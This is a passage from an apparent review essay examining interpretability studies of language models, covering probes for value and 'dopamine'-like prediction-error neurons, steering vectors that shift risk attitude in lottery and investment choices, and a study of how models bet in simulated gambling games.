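Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and name two unresolved problems. One is that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values. Models can depend heavily on such coordinates, so zeroing them could break the calculation whatever they represent. The researchers compared the value neurons in layer 2 with four sets chosen by methods for finding unusually large or influential parts of a network. Maths accuracy was between 65.8% and 76.0% after removing those sets, compared with 37.0%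 after removing the value neurons. This makes overlap a less likely explanation in that layer, but the comparison doesn't cover layer 5. Setting each coordinate to its average instead of zero would be a gentler test, because it would remove information about the current problem while keeping the coordinate at its usual level.

The other problem is that a probe trained on different samples of the model's answers might select different coordinates. There is some evidence of consistency across models, because the top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen model and in a version trained by reinforcement learning overlapped far more than expected by chance. The published overlap of 0.283 (shared coordinates divided by all those in either set) means about 16 of each model's 36 coordinates were the same. But the two sets might overlap just because the method tends to pick coordinates with large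 values.

### The "dopamine" probe

To find dopamine neurons in a language model, Xu and colleagues divided each of its responses into paragraphs. At every paragraph boundary, they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it was right. A paragraph's TD error was the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. If three of ten attempts succeed before a paragraph and eight of ten succeed after it, the error is about +0.5.

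The researchers trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's activity. They rescaled each coordinate within a response, so that coordinates with large values wouldn't dominate, and averaged it over the paragraph. They repeated the pruning test and again found that a small share of the coordinates was enough.

They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3. Leaving out small errors is reasonable because they are mostly noise when a success rate comes from a few attempts. But the filter also makes the task easier, because it leaves mainly clear progress and clear mistakes. If half of the remaining errors were positive and half negative, a probe that recognised only their sign would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with them. The probe's correlation was 0.28 on average across the layers of the 7B model, and 0.15 when they included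 errors as small as 0.1.

For example, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found an important step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The method selected the same coordinate on a second set of maths problems. These examples are suggestive, but a few chosen responses can't show how reliable the pattern is.

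The researchers also removed the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers, which shifted the peaks and dips of coordinate 1517. Removing a random 20% had little effect. The shift is weak evidence for a connected reward system, since removing just 1% of value neurons had already severely impaired the model's maths.

When the probe chose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy across three models rose to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative. The model's activity therefore contains information about whether a step helped. But an outside program read that information and made the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

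### How far the comparison with dopamine goes

Dopamine signals in the brain change synapses, but nothing in Xu and colleagues' experiments changes the model's weights while it writes an answer. Reinforcement learning does change the weights during training, but the training program calculates those changes from the graded answers and doesn't use the coordinates that the probe selected. The model's dopamine neurons could still affect later paragraphs, for example by making the model go back after a mistake. Testing this would require raising or lowering the activity of those neurons after a paragraph and observing what the model does next. Xu and colleagues removed value neurons but not dopamine neurons.

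Demircan and colleagues' feature comes closer to a teaching signal, because disturbing it changed later value estimates and choices within the same prompt. But they read and changed the feature just before each choice, rather than when the points arrived, so the feature may have affected the current choice directly instead of helping the model learn from the last result. Changing it only when the points arrive would distinguish between these two possibilities.

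Broadcasting is a weaker point of comparison than it seems. Later layers can read any coordinate of the residual stream, so every signal in a language model is as widely available as a reward prediction error.

An error signal must also subtract what the system expected. Coordinate 1517's peaks and dips fit a signed error, but the coordinate might only track the current chance of success. The filter makes this harder to rule out. Suppose the chances of success before and after a paragraph are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance afterwards then has a correlation with the error of 0.71 across all paragraphs and 0.89 across those that pass the filter. Real paragraphs don't follow this simple pattern, but a signal that tracks only the chance of success could still be mistaken for an error signal.

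Schultz and colleagues' experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could compare paragraphs that end with the same chance of success but start from different ones:

| Chance of success before and after | TD error | Value signal | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.4 | High | High |
| 0.9 to 0.9 | 0 | High | None |

A change in confidence is even harder to separate from the TD error, because there is no reward until the end of the answer. With r = 0 and γ close to 1, the TD error is just the change in the chance of success, which is the same as the change in confidence if the model's confidence is accurate. The model also isn't told whether its final answer was right, so it has no equivalent of the monkey's missing juice. Demircan and colleagues' task does have one, because the points appear in the prompt.

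Confidence might also show in the wording, such as "wait" before a correction. Researchers could check for this by comparing good and bad paragraphs that the model wrote with equal confidence. *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models* describes a similar check on a different signal. The researchers trained models to move through text mazes where one arbitrary emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. They used the difference between the models' activity before rewarded moves and before penalised moves to define a direction. This direction was more active for correct than for incorrect answers to maths and knowledge questions, even among answers with similar confidence. This suggests that models represent something about success beyond confidence, but it isn't evidence of a prediction error.

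Xu and colleagues say that the names they give the model's neurons describe "analogies in computational role" and don't establish a biological correspondence. That answers the objection that a language model has no dopamine, but it doesn't settle whether the computational role is the same, because in the brain that role includes driving learning as well as signaling errors. "Value neurons" is the better-supported name, at least if "value" means only the chance of a correct answer.

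### Reward error is not risk

Even a perfect match with the TD error would not show that a model represents risk. In their 2005 reply, Fiorillo and colleagues compare a 10% chance of $100 with a certain $10. Both have an expected value of $10, so in a standard TD model they produce the same error when the offer appears, even though their variances are 900 and 0. A TD error also differs from a risk prediction error, which has the same sign for an unlikely win and an equally unlikely loss.

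The maths problems show the difference, because opposite errors can have the same effect on risk. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). A paragraph that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 has an error of +0.4, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 has an error of −0.4, but both reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.09.

Neither language-model study could have found a separate signal for the spread of payoffs. In Xu and colleagues' task, the chance of success determines the variance, so any signal that encodes the chance of success also determines the variance. In Demircan and colleagues' two-step task, each sequence of choices always earned the same number of points until the rules changed. A test of distributional coding would need options with the same average payoff but different spreads, like the three in the earlier table. Researchers could then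 check whether different coordinates predict different payoffs for each risky option but the same payoff for the sure one.

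## Directions in language models that change risk attitude

A language model could track the spread of a gamble's payoffs whether its choices favor a wide spread, avoid it or are unaffected by it. Several research groups report directions in a model's activity that change this risk attitude. But steering along them can also change choices by raising the model's estimate of the payoffs or the danger, or by making its choices less consistent. The interpretation of such a direction therefore depends on how the researchers measured risk attitude.

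### Measuring a model's risk attitude

One way to measure a model's risk attitude is to ask for its certainty equivalent. Zhu and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that it had $100 and asked for the most it would pay to play a gamble. If a model would pay $37.50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, its risk aversion is measured by the $12.50 difference between that price and the gamble's expected value of $50. The price alone is not a good measure because it also depends on the size of the payoffs.

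Another method is to offer options with the same expected value, such as that gamble and a sure $50. A risk-averse model usually takes the sure payment. But a model that answers at random takes each option half the time, which looks the same as indifference to risk. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the sure payment, S. If the model values a gamble at its expected value plus ρ times its variance, the probability that it gambles is:

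P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (EV + ρ · variance − S)))

β measures how consistently the model picks the option it values more, and ρ measures its attitude to variance. The even chance of $100 or nothing has a variance of 2,500. If ρ is −0.005, the model is indifferent when S is 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = $37.50. Changing ρ moves this switching point, while changing β only makes the switch sharper or more gradual. *Sparks of Rationality* plotted such curves for models steered towards fear or anger. One of its two methods of inducing fear made Qwen3-8B gamble so rarely that the researchers couldn't fit a stable curve.

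Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, had six open models choose between lotteries in randomly generated pairs, some with equal expected values, and fitted a range of economic theories to the choices. The best theory predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices between new lotteries but only 60% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's, so a fitted risk attitude describes little of the DeepSeek model's behaviour.

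They also gave the models a 13-question risk-tolerance scale from financial planning. One question offers $1,000 for sure, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, and each option earns a higher risk score than the one before. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a model that chose only by expected value would get the highest risk score.

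Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models flew a simulated drone, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, a model first judged how risky the situation was and then chose how cautiously to act. This separates models that misjudge danger from models that accept it. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. "Risk" in this study is closer to hazard than to outcome variance, and the study measured only the models' behaviour, not their internal activity.

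Most steering experiments use much smaller open models, and their results may not carry over to larger ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models grew larger or more advanced.

### From 3,000 choices to a steering vector

Zhu and colleagues mapped Gemma's preferences using Markov chain Monte Carlo. On each trial, Gemma chose between two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed for the next trial, and a new random gamble replaced the other. The prompt contained no record of earlier choices. Across 3,000 choices, the gambles Gemma preferred appeared more often among its selections.

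The method assumes that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability:

P(choose z′) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Here π is the height of the preference map. If the model chooses z′ over z three times out of four, π is three times as large at z′ as at z.

The researchers then looked for activity that matched the map. They described one gamble at a time, asked the model to say in one word how much the gamble appealed to it, and recorded the residual stream. They predicted the height of the map from this activity using Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The weights, scaled to a length of 1, became the steering vector. The researchers made a second vector in the same way from the model's certainty equivalents.

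To test the vectors, they added each one to the residual stream at every token, multiplied by up to 900 in either direction. The model then chose between a risky and a sure option in four cases:

| Risky option | Sure option | Expected value, risky minus sure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | +$200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | 0 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$200 |
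| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | 0 |

Adding either vector made risky choices more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. Both vectors had much more effect than the one from the word lists, which mixed risk with loss. Steering had almost no effect on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which always chose the risky option in these four cases.

The vectors also changed how the model rated and wrote about 150 real-world events. Adding the vector from the preference map led the model to describe stealing a cable television connection as a "slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. Subtracting it led the model to use phrases such as "never right" more often.

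### Risk or attractiveness?

Because the preference map also reflects expected value, the vector may represent how attractive a gamble is instead of the model's attitude to risk. Three options from the map show the difference:

| Option | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $50 | $50 | 0 |
| Sure $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Even chance of $0 or $100 | $50 | 2,500 |

A signal for attractiveness should be strongest for the sure $100. A signal for variance should be strongest for the gamble and equal for the two sure payments.

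Variance could have only a small influence on the preference map. Across all possible gambles with these three payoffs, expected value and variance are uncorrelated. For a model with a ρ of −0.005, which is risk averse enough to value the gamble in the table at only $37.50, expected value accounts for about 98% of the variation in its valuations and variance for the other 2%. Gemma's actual map didn't match the predictions of either expected utility theory or prospect theory, so it probably reflects more than expected value. But most of what a regression could extract from it is probably still attractiveness, especially as the prompt asked how much each gamble appealed to the model.

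The vector built from certainty equivalents has the same problem, because the researchers didn't subtract each gamble's expected value from its certainty equivalent. The difference would have reflected risk attitude.

The four test choices provide some evidence against this objection. The two options have equal expected values in two of the choices and differ by only $200 in the other two. Steering also acted on every token, including the description of the sure payment. If the vector made both options more attractive by the same amount, it shouldn't have changed the model's choice.

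But the vector might make the model more optimistic. If a 5% chance of winning $100 seemed like a 10% chance, the gamble would seem worth $10, more than the sure $5. If a 5% chance of losing $100 seemed like a 2% chance, the expected loss would seem to be $2, less than the sure loss of $5. An optimistic model would therefore take more risks with both gains and losses, even if its attitude to variance stayed the same.

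The order of the options could also have affected the results. The example prompt lists the risky option as A and the sure one as B, and the paper describes randomising the order only for the original 3,000 choices. If the order was fixed in the test, a vector that made the model more likely to answer "A" would appear to increase risk seeking.

The effect on the ratings also suggests that the vector changes more than risk attitude. Someone who enjoys skydiving can still rate it as dangerous, so a vector that changed only risk attitude should not change the model's risk estimates. But this one made the model describe theft as less serious. A general shift towards approval would explain this better than a preference for variance.

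*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can have such a general preference signal. The researchers added a preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing another. This controlled which task the model chose, even when one was harmful and the other benign, while a random vector had no effect. The same method could test whether Zhu and colleagues' vector represents attractiveness. If it does, adding it only to the description of the sure payment should make the model choose that payment more often.

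A more recent study has a similar confound. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) trained a probe on choices between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a varying reward. The gamble's expected value and standard deviation both rise with the reward, so a probe that predicts when the model will gamble may detect only that the expected value is high.

### Does perception come before decision?

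Zhu and colleagues found that the best layer for steering depended on the task. Both vectors worked best at layer 39 of the model's 42 for changing choices between gambles. For changing risk ratings, the vector from the preference map worked best at layer 8, and the one from certainty equivalents at layer 28. Zhu and colleagues compare this pattern with evidence that perception comes before decision making in people.

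The comparison is weak because the layer where steering works best may not be the layer where the model does the calculation. A vector added at layer 8 passes through more than 30 later layers, which can transform it before it affects the answer. In the study of preferences between tasks, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. The ratings and choices also came from separate prompts, so the model's rating of an event couldn't have influenced its choice between gambles.

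Results from the smaller Gemma model don't confirm the order either. Steering with the map vector worked best for changing ratings at layer 15 of 26, more than halfway through the model instead of about a fifth of the way. Steering barely changed the model's choices, so the researchers couldn't compare this layer with the best one for choices.

### A risk axis that also changes patience

*Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs Mirrors Human Biases* (Leng and Nguyen, 2025) concludes that several language models represent risk preference along a single axis. Leng and Nguyen used contrasting prompts to elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, then trained a sparse linear probe to find this "risk axis" in the models' activity. A model's position on the axis predicted its choices between lotteries, and small shifts along it changed those choices in the intended direction.

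Steering also changed the models' patience, which economists measure with a discount rate. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10% a year, and a more patient person has a lower rate. Steering towards risk seeking made the models more patient, lowering their discount rates, and steering towards risk aversion did the opposite. Steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money with another player.

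According to the abstract, this is the reverse of the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. Yet the title claims that the link between risk and patience "mirrors human biases". The models' risk aversion and preference for earlier rewards each resemble a human tendency, but the link between them does not. When Leng presented the work in January 2026, the title no longer contained those words, and the abstract suggested that risk and patience are linked differently in models than in people.

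A preference for large numbers could explain both effects. In a typical lottery choice, the risky option has the largest possible payoff. In a typical choice between a reward now and a reward later, the later reward is larger. If a direction gave more weight to the largest amount, the model would look both more risk seeking and more patient.

A choice between two gambles, each with an expected value of $50, could test this explanation. One pays $95 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $45, which gives a variance of 225. The other pays $62.50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which gives a variance of 625. A model steered towards a taste for variance should choose the second gamble more often, while a model steered towards large numbers should choose the first more often.

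### The "financial risk" feature

Chen and colleagues steered single SAE features instead of a direction fitted to choices. In an earlier version of their paper, Gemma-2-9B-IT divided money between bonds and the S&P 500, an index of shares in large American companies. The researchers repeated the question 100 times at each steering strength and recorded the average percentage that went into shares:

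| Steering strength | "Financial risk" | "Financial performance" | "Wealth success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 47.5% | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| 0 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| +100 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 50.3% |

Strengthening the "financial risk" feature moved money from shares to bonds. It also made the model choose a bond fund over a startup in 28% of answers, up from 2%. Weakening the feature had a less regular effect, as the percentage in shares hardly changed between strengths of 0 and −75 and then jumped at −100.

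The other two features changed the amount invested in shares at least as much, although their labels don't mention risk. That amount depends on how profitable shares seem as well as on risk attitude, so a feature's effect on it doesn't show what the feature represents.

Strengthening the "financial risk" feature could move money into bonds in at least three ways. The feature might carry an estimate of the variance of share returns. It might make the model less likely to choose any option that sounds dangerous. Or it might represent the topic of financial risk, so that strengthening it has much the same effect as adding a paragraph about market crashes to the prompt.

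The version from November 2026 uses the "avoidance and caution" feature instead, which makes the second explanation more likely. Its main prompt describes a share fund as "higher risk, potentially higher return" and government bonds as "low risk, low return", without any probabilities or payoffs. The model could avoid the fund just by responding to the words "higher risk". To help distinguish the explanations, researchers could give the payoffs and leave out the descriptions of risk, or label the option with the higher variance "low risk".

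A prompt can produce a similar change in behaviour. When Chen and colleagues told the model to be more risk averse, it also became more likely to choose bonds. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a cautious prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the risk-tolerance scale from 25.6 to 14.7, and an aggressive prompt raised it to 42.2.

Chen and colleagues argue that steering gives better control than prompting. As they strengthened the feature, the probability of choosing bonds rose gradually. When they asked the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk averse, the probability changed in jumps, and GPT-5.5 also responded to prompts in jumps. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers chose the steering strengths to produce roughly equal steps in the probability but did not calibrate the prompts this way.

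Chen and colleagues also compared the side effects of prompting and steering. An instruction to be more risk averse changed the activity of features for other economic topics, in one case by about half as much as for risk aversion. Steering changed the activity of those features much less. But steering adds only one feature's direction at one layer, while a prompt affects the model from the first layer onwards, so a difference in side effects is expected. The small side effects that Chen and colleagues measured also don't rule out larger ones in later layers, where Duan found that steering one feature can disturb many others.

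The best control was a choice between two projects, worth $12 million and $7 million, that the prompt described as equally risky. Risk attitude shouldn't affect this choice. The model chose the $12 million project at every steering strength, but it chose the $7 million project when instructions to be risk averse became strong enough.

This is good evidence that the feature doesn't simply damage the model's ability to compare payoffs. It is half of a double dissociation, although a $5 million gap is too large to reveal a slight loss of sensitivity. But it can't distinguish variance from caution, because neither project was described as more dangerous.

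### Do risk directions work on other tasks?

If a direction represents risk attitude in general, it should affect more than the task used to find it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this with nine ways of building risk directions in four open models. They measured behaviour in a card game and in the balloon game. Both games let a player keep going for a larger reward at the risk of a loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

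The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test had a clearly larger effect than random directions:

| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

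Directions built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as bigger risk takers, but didn't make them take more risks. Directions built from the models' own choices had the strongest effect on behaviour. But when the researchers used directions from one game on the other, only 7% of the effect remained, even though both games involve deciding how far to push one's luck.

The task instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but wording explained much of their effect on behaviour. One instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", so the direction built from it could have made the model prefer larger quantities. After the researchers removed directions for quantities and other surface cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

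These results are hard to reconcile with a single risk axis that controls all risky behaviour. Leng and Nguyen's axis may work across many lotteries because lotteries have a similar format. In Kocielnik and colleagues' games, turning over another card changes the expected value, the variance and the chance of a loss together, so these games don't isolate variance either.

A direction can also be readable without affecting choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a loss on an investment they still hold, and less after selling it at a loss. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished open from settled outcomes, including on new prompts.

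The strength of this signal did not significantly predict bet size after the researchers controlled for features of the prompt, such as its topic and the amounts involved. A rise of one standard deviation went with a bet about 84 Swiss francs larger without these controls and about 5 francs larger with them.

Steering had no reliable effect on bets or on a rating of risk preference. Average bets rose slightly whether the researchers steered the model's activity towards settled or open outcomes, and the median change was zero. The steering may have been too weak, because it also barely changed the model's answers to direct questions about whether an outcome was settled. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that this information has no effect on the model's bets.

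### A test that isolates variance

No study appears to have varied expected value, variance and probability independently and looked for each one in a language model's activity. Wang and colleagues included pairs of lotteries with equal expected values, but measured only choices. Zhu and colleagues' gambles vary in both expected value and variance, so they would be a good starting point. Researchers could train a separate probe to predict each quantity, instead of a single probe to predict the model's preference.

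Four gambles without any losses show how to separate the quantities:

| Gamble | Expected value | Variance | Chance of the higher payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $50 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| $40 or $60 | $50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| $100 or $200 | $150 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| $25 or $150 | $50 | 2,500 | 0.2 |

Compared with the first gamble, the second changes only the variance, the third changes only the expected value, and the fourth changes the probability and therefore also the skewness. A variance signal should be weaker for the second gamble and equally strong for the other three. Researchers would need many such sets, with different amounts and wordings, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting particular numbers.

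Researchers could then steer the model along the variance direction and have it choose between a sure $50 and each of the three gambles with that expected value. If the model treats the added activity as extra variance, a risk-averse model should choose the sure payment more often, and a risk-seeking one less often. Steering along a direction for risk attitude should instead change the choices most when the gamble's variance is 2,500, much less when it is 100, and not at all when the model chooses between two sure payments.

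## Internal signals when language models gamble

In the lottery experiments, a model made separate choices whose results didn't carry over, whereas a gambler makes a series of bets and each result changes how much money is left. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, by Lee, Shin and colleagues, studies how six language models behave in this setting and examines the internal activity of two of them. The first version appeared in September 2025. The November 2026 version, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, replaced much of the internal analysis. The results here come from that later version unless stated otherwise.

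### Three measures of betting

The study scores each game on three indicators that it takes from clinical research on gambling. All three use the share of the balance that the model stakes:

r = bet / balance before the bet

betting aggression = average of r over all bets

loss chasing = average of max(0, (r_next − r) / r) over lost bets that another bet follows

extreme betting = share of bets with r of at least 0.5

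Take a short game in which a win pays three times the stake:

| Bet | Balance | Stake | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $20 | 0.20 | Lost |
| 2 | $80 | $32 | 0.40 | Lost |
| 3 | $48 | $36 | 0.75 | Won |

Betting aggression is (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.45. After the first loss r rises by 100%, and after the second by 87.5%, so loss chasing, the average of the two, is 0.94. One of the three bets is extreme, so the extreme-betting score is 0.33. The player finishes with $120, which shows that a player can score high on all three indicators and still make a profit.

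The balance affects these scores even when the player always bets the same amount. If someone bets $10 from $100, loses, and bets $10 again, the ratio of bet to balance, r, rises from 0.10 to 0.11, which produces a small loss-chasing score. Any search for internal signals therefore has to account for the balance.

### A losing slot machine and two other games

In the main game, a model starts with $100 and can bet on a slot machine or quit. The machine wins 30% of the time and pays three times the bet, so each dollar bet loses $0.10 on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10), and quitting immediately maximises expected value.

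For a stake b, the outcome variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (3b)² = 1.89b². Doubling a $10 bet raises the variance from 189 to 756, the expected loss from $1 to $2, and the largest possible loss from $10 to $20. Researchers therefore can't tell from bet size which of these quantities a model responds to.

The researchers tested every combination of five optional additions to the prompt: an instruction to set a goal, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the odds. Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose the stake.

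The other two games test whether the findings generalise. In the investment game, the model picks one of four options that differ in risk. In the mystery wheel, it decides whether to spin. Both games also have a version in which the model chooses how much to bet.

### Free bets and bankruptcy

On the slot machine, every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own stakes:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, free stake | Average free stake |
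|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.8 |

This comparison favours the fixed bets. A player who stakes $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to lose $100, and the chance of losing the first ten bets is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A player who is allowed to stake the whole balance, and does so, has a 70% chance of losing it on that bet.

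Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which fixed and variable bets had the same maximum. The model either had to bet exactly $10, $30, $50 or $70, or could bet any amount up to that maximum. With all five instructions in the prompt, variable bets led to more bankruptcies in all 12 combinations of three models and four maximums, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. At $70, the bankruptcy rate rose from 0% with fixed bets to 40% with variable bets for GPT-4o-mini, and from 20% to 62% for Gemini.

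When the prompt included none of the five instructions, the bankruptcy rate was higher with free stakes in two comparisons, lower in two and tied in eight. The ties came from the two GPT models, which never went bankrupt with this prompt. So the effect of free stakes depends on the prompt, but not on a higher maximum stake.

A further experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B separated the freedoms that come with choosing a stake:

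| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | $67.8 | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.6 | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.9 | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.1 | 15.1 |

When the model could revise its stake each round, it bet less per round but was more likely to keep playing. After a first loss, it bet again in every game, compared with 45% of games when it set its stake only once. In a game that loses 10% of each bet on average, playing for long enough leads to bankruptcy at almost any stake. These results are therefore better evidence that the model fails to stop than that it tends to make large bets. Asking for a new stake every round may itself suggest that the model should keep playing.

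Setting a goal roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, a larger effect than the instruction to maximise rewards had. But a goal can make large bets sensible. A player with $100 who wants to reach $200 succeeds about a quarter of the time by betting $10 at a time. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything if one win can't reach $200, succeeds about 45% of the time because the player makes fewer losing bets.

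This defence fails if the player doesn't stop at the goal, and the models often changed their goals. By a strict count, the four models that the researchers accessed through companies' interfaces did so in 36.8% of games with the goal instruction and in almost none without it.

The models also continued to gamble when the prompt told them that the game had a negative expected value and that it was best to stop immediately. When the models could choose their own bets up to $70, this instruction cut LLaMA's bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% and Gemini's from 32% to 2%. Gemini's earlier losses may therefore have come largely from misunderstanding the task, but LLaMA's are harder to explain that way.

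### Predicting bets from SAE features

Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B have open weights, so the researchers could record their activity just before each decision. They first predicted each indicator from the balance and the round number, and subtracted that prediction. They then used the 200 most relevant SAE features at layer 22 to predict what remained. The results below are R² values, the share of the remaining variation that the features predict in new games. A dash marks a weak or unreliable prediction:

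| Model and indicator | Slot machine | Investment | Mystery wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, betting aggression | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, loss chasing | 0.06 | – | 0.11 |
| Gemma, extreme betting | 0.05 | – | – |
| LLaMA, betting aggression | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA, loss chasing | 0.11 | – | 0.15 |
| LLaMA, extreme betting | 0.04 | 0.31 | – |

All but one of the values are below 0.3, but they are well above those from shuffled data, so the features carry some information about the coming bet. In a related analysis of Gemma on the slot machine, ordinary facts from the game log predicted 14% of the variation, the features predicted 17%, and both together predicted 20%. With a more detailed log of 65 facts, the features added 4.4 percentage points with one way of dividing the data and 0.2 with another.

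A model that is about to write "$50" must already carry some information about that answer, so the features may detect the planned bet rather than an estimate of its risk. Distinguishing the two would require recording activity before the model chooses and varying the odds while the stake stays the same, but the slot machine's odds never change.

Predictions of betting aggression improved when the prompt included a goal, even among bets made at similar balances. The model could represent risk more strongly when it has a goal, or its bets could vary more, which would give the features more variation to predict.

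### Weak transfer between games

A general signal for risky betting should work in all three games. The SAE features that best predicted loss chasing on the slot machine did worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel, and the best features from the wheel also failed on the slot machine. Between any two games, the 200 best features for betting aggression overlapped by 56% to 67% in Gemma but only 6% to 14% in LLaMA.

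The researchers found more in common across games when they used the full activity vector to distinguish games that ended in bankruptcy from games the model chose to leave. In Gemma, the best readout directions for different games were almost perpendicular, yet a readout trained on one game often worked on another. A readout trained on the slot machine ranked a mystery-wheel game that ended in bankruptcy above one the model chose to leave 92% of the time, where chance is 50%. Almost perpendicular readout directions therefore don't show that a model codes two tasks separately.

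The researchers also built a low-dimensional subspace from two games and tested it on the third. At Gemma's layer 12, a single shared direction did better than random directions and shuffled labels in all three games. But bankrupt games end with little money, so the shared direction might only track the balance. After they removed the balance from the activity at layer 22, Gemma's shared direction did worse than random ones. LLaMA's remained slightly better, by 0.6 to 10 percentage points. The evidence for a shared representation of risky play is therefore weak.

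### Moving the wager

To see whether any of these signals affects betting, Lee and colleagues compared two ways of building a steering vector. The readout direction converts the weights on the 200 SAE features back into a direction in the residual stream. The behaviour-built direction uses no SAE. The researchers took the quarter of slot-machine rounds with the boldest bets for the balance and round number, and the quarter with the most cautious ones, and subtracted the average activity:

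v = average h before bold bets − average h before cautious bets

They added each direction at six consecutive layers, with strengths from −3 to +3, and measured what share of its balance the model bet.

In Gemma, each added unit of the behaviour-built direction raised this share by 4.6 percentage points, far more than random directions did. The readout direction raised it by 0.8 points, which was within the random range. In LLaMA, adding the behaviour-built direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions only at the strongest dose. Deleting the behaviour-built direction from the models' activity cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Deleting the readout direction had no reliable effect in either model.

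An additional test in the appendix makes it unlikely that these models represent risk in one place and set the wager in another. The test predicted the same target directly from Gemma's activity, without the SAE. With the resulting direction, the average bet rose from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. The test didn't compare this direction with random ones, but the increase is close to that of the behaviour-built direction. The problem therefore seems to lie in the SAE-based readout. Differences between a probe's weights and the activity pattern can't fully explain the problem, because the direct prediction also used probe weights.

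It is still uncertain what the direction built from behaviour represents. Like the directions that changed lottery choices, it could make the model prefer large numbers, expect to win or care less about losing. Asking the steered model to pick a number in a task without gambling would test whether it prefers large numbers. In Gemma, the direction had a slightly stronger effect after losses than after wins, which is consistent with a role in loss chasing.

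### Bold in one game, cautious in another

Before steering Gemma across games, the researchers used the angles between directions to predict whether each direction would raise or lower risk taking. They planned ten main tests and required eight to succeed, but only seven did. Three of the ten tested a direction on the game it came from, and two of those succeeded.

All three failures were on the mystery wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time, so it had little room to increase. The other results followed the predictions, but a correct prediction didn't always mean that boldness carried over between games. The slot-machine direction made Gemma bet more on the slot machine but choose risky investments less often. The direction from risky investments lowered its slot-machine bets. Even a "shared" direction extracted from all three games had opposite effects on these two games.

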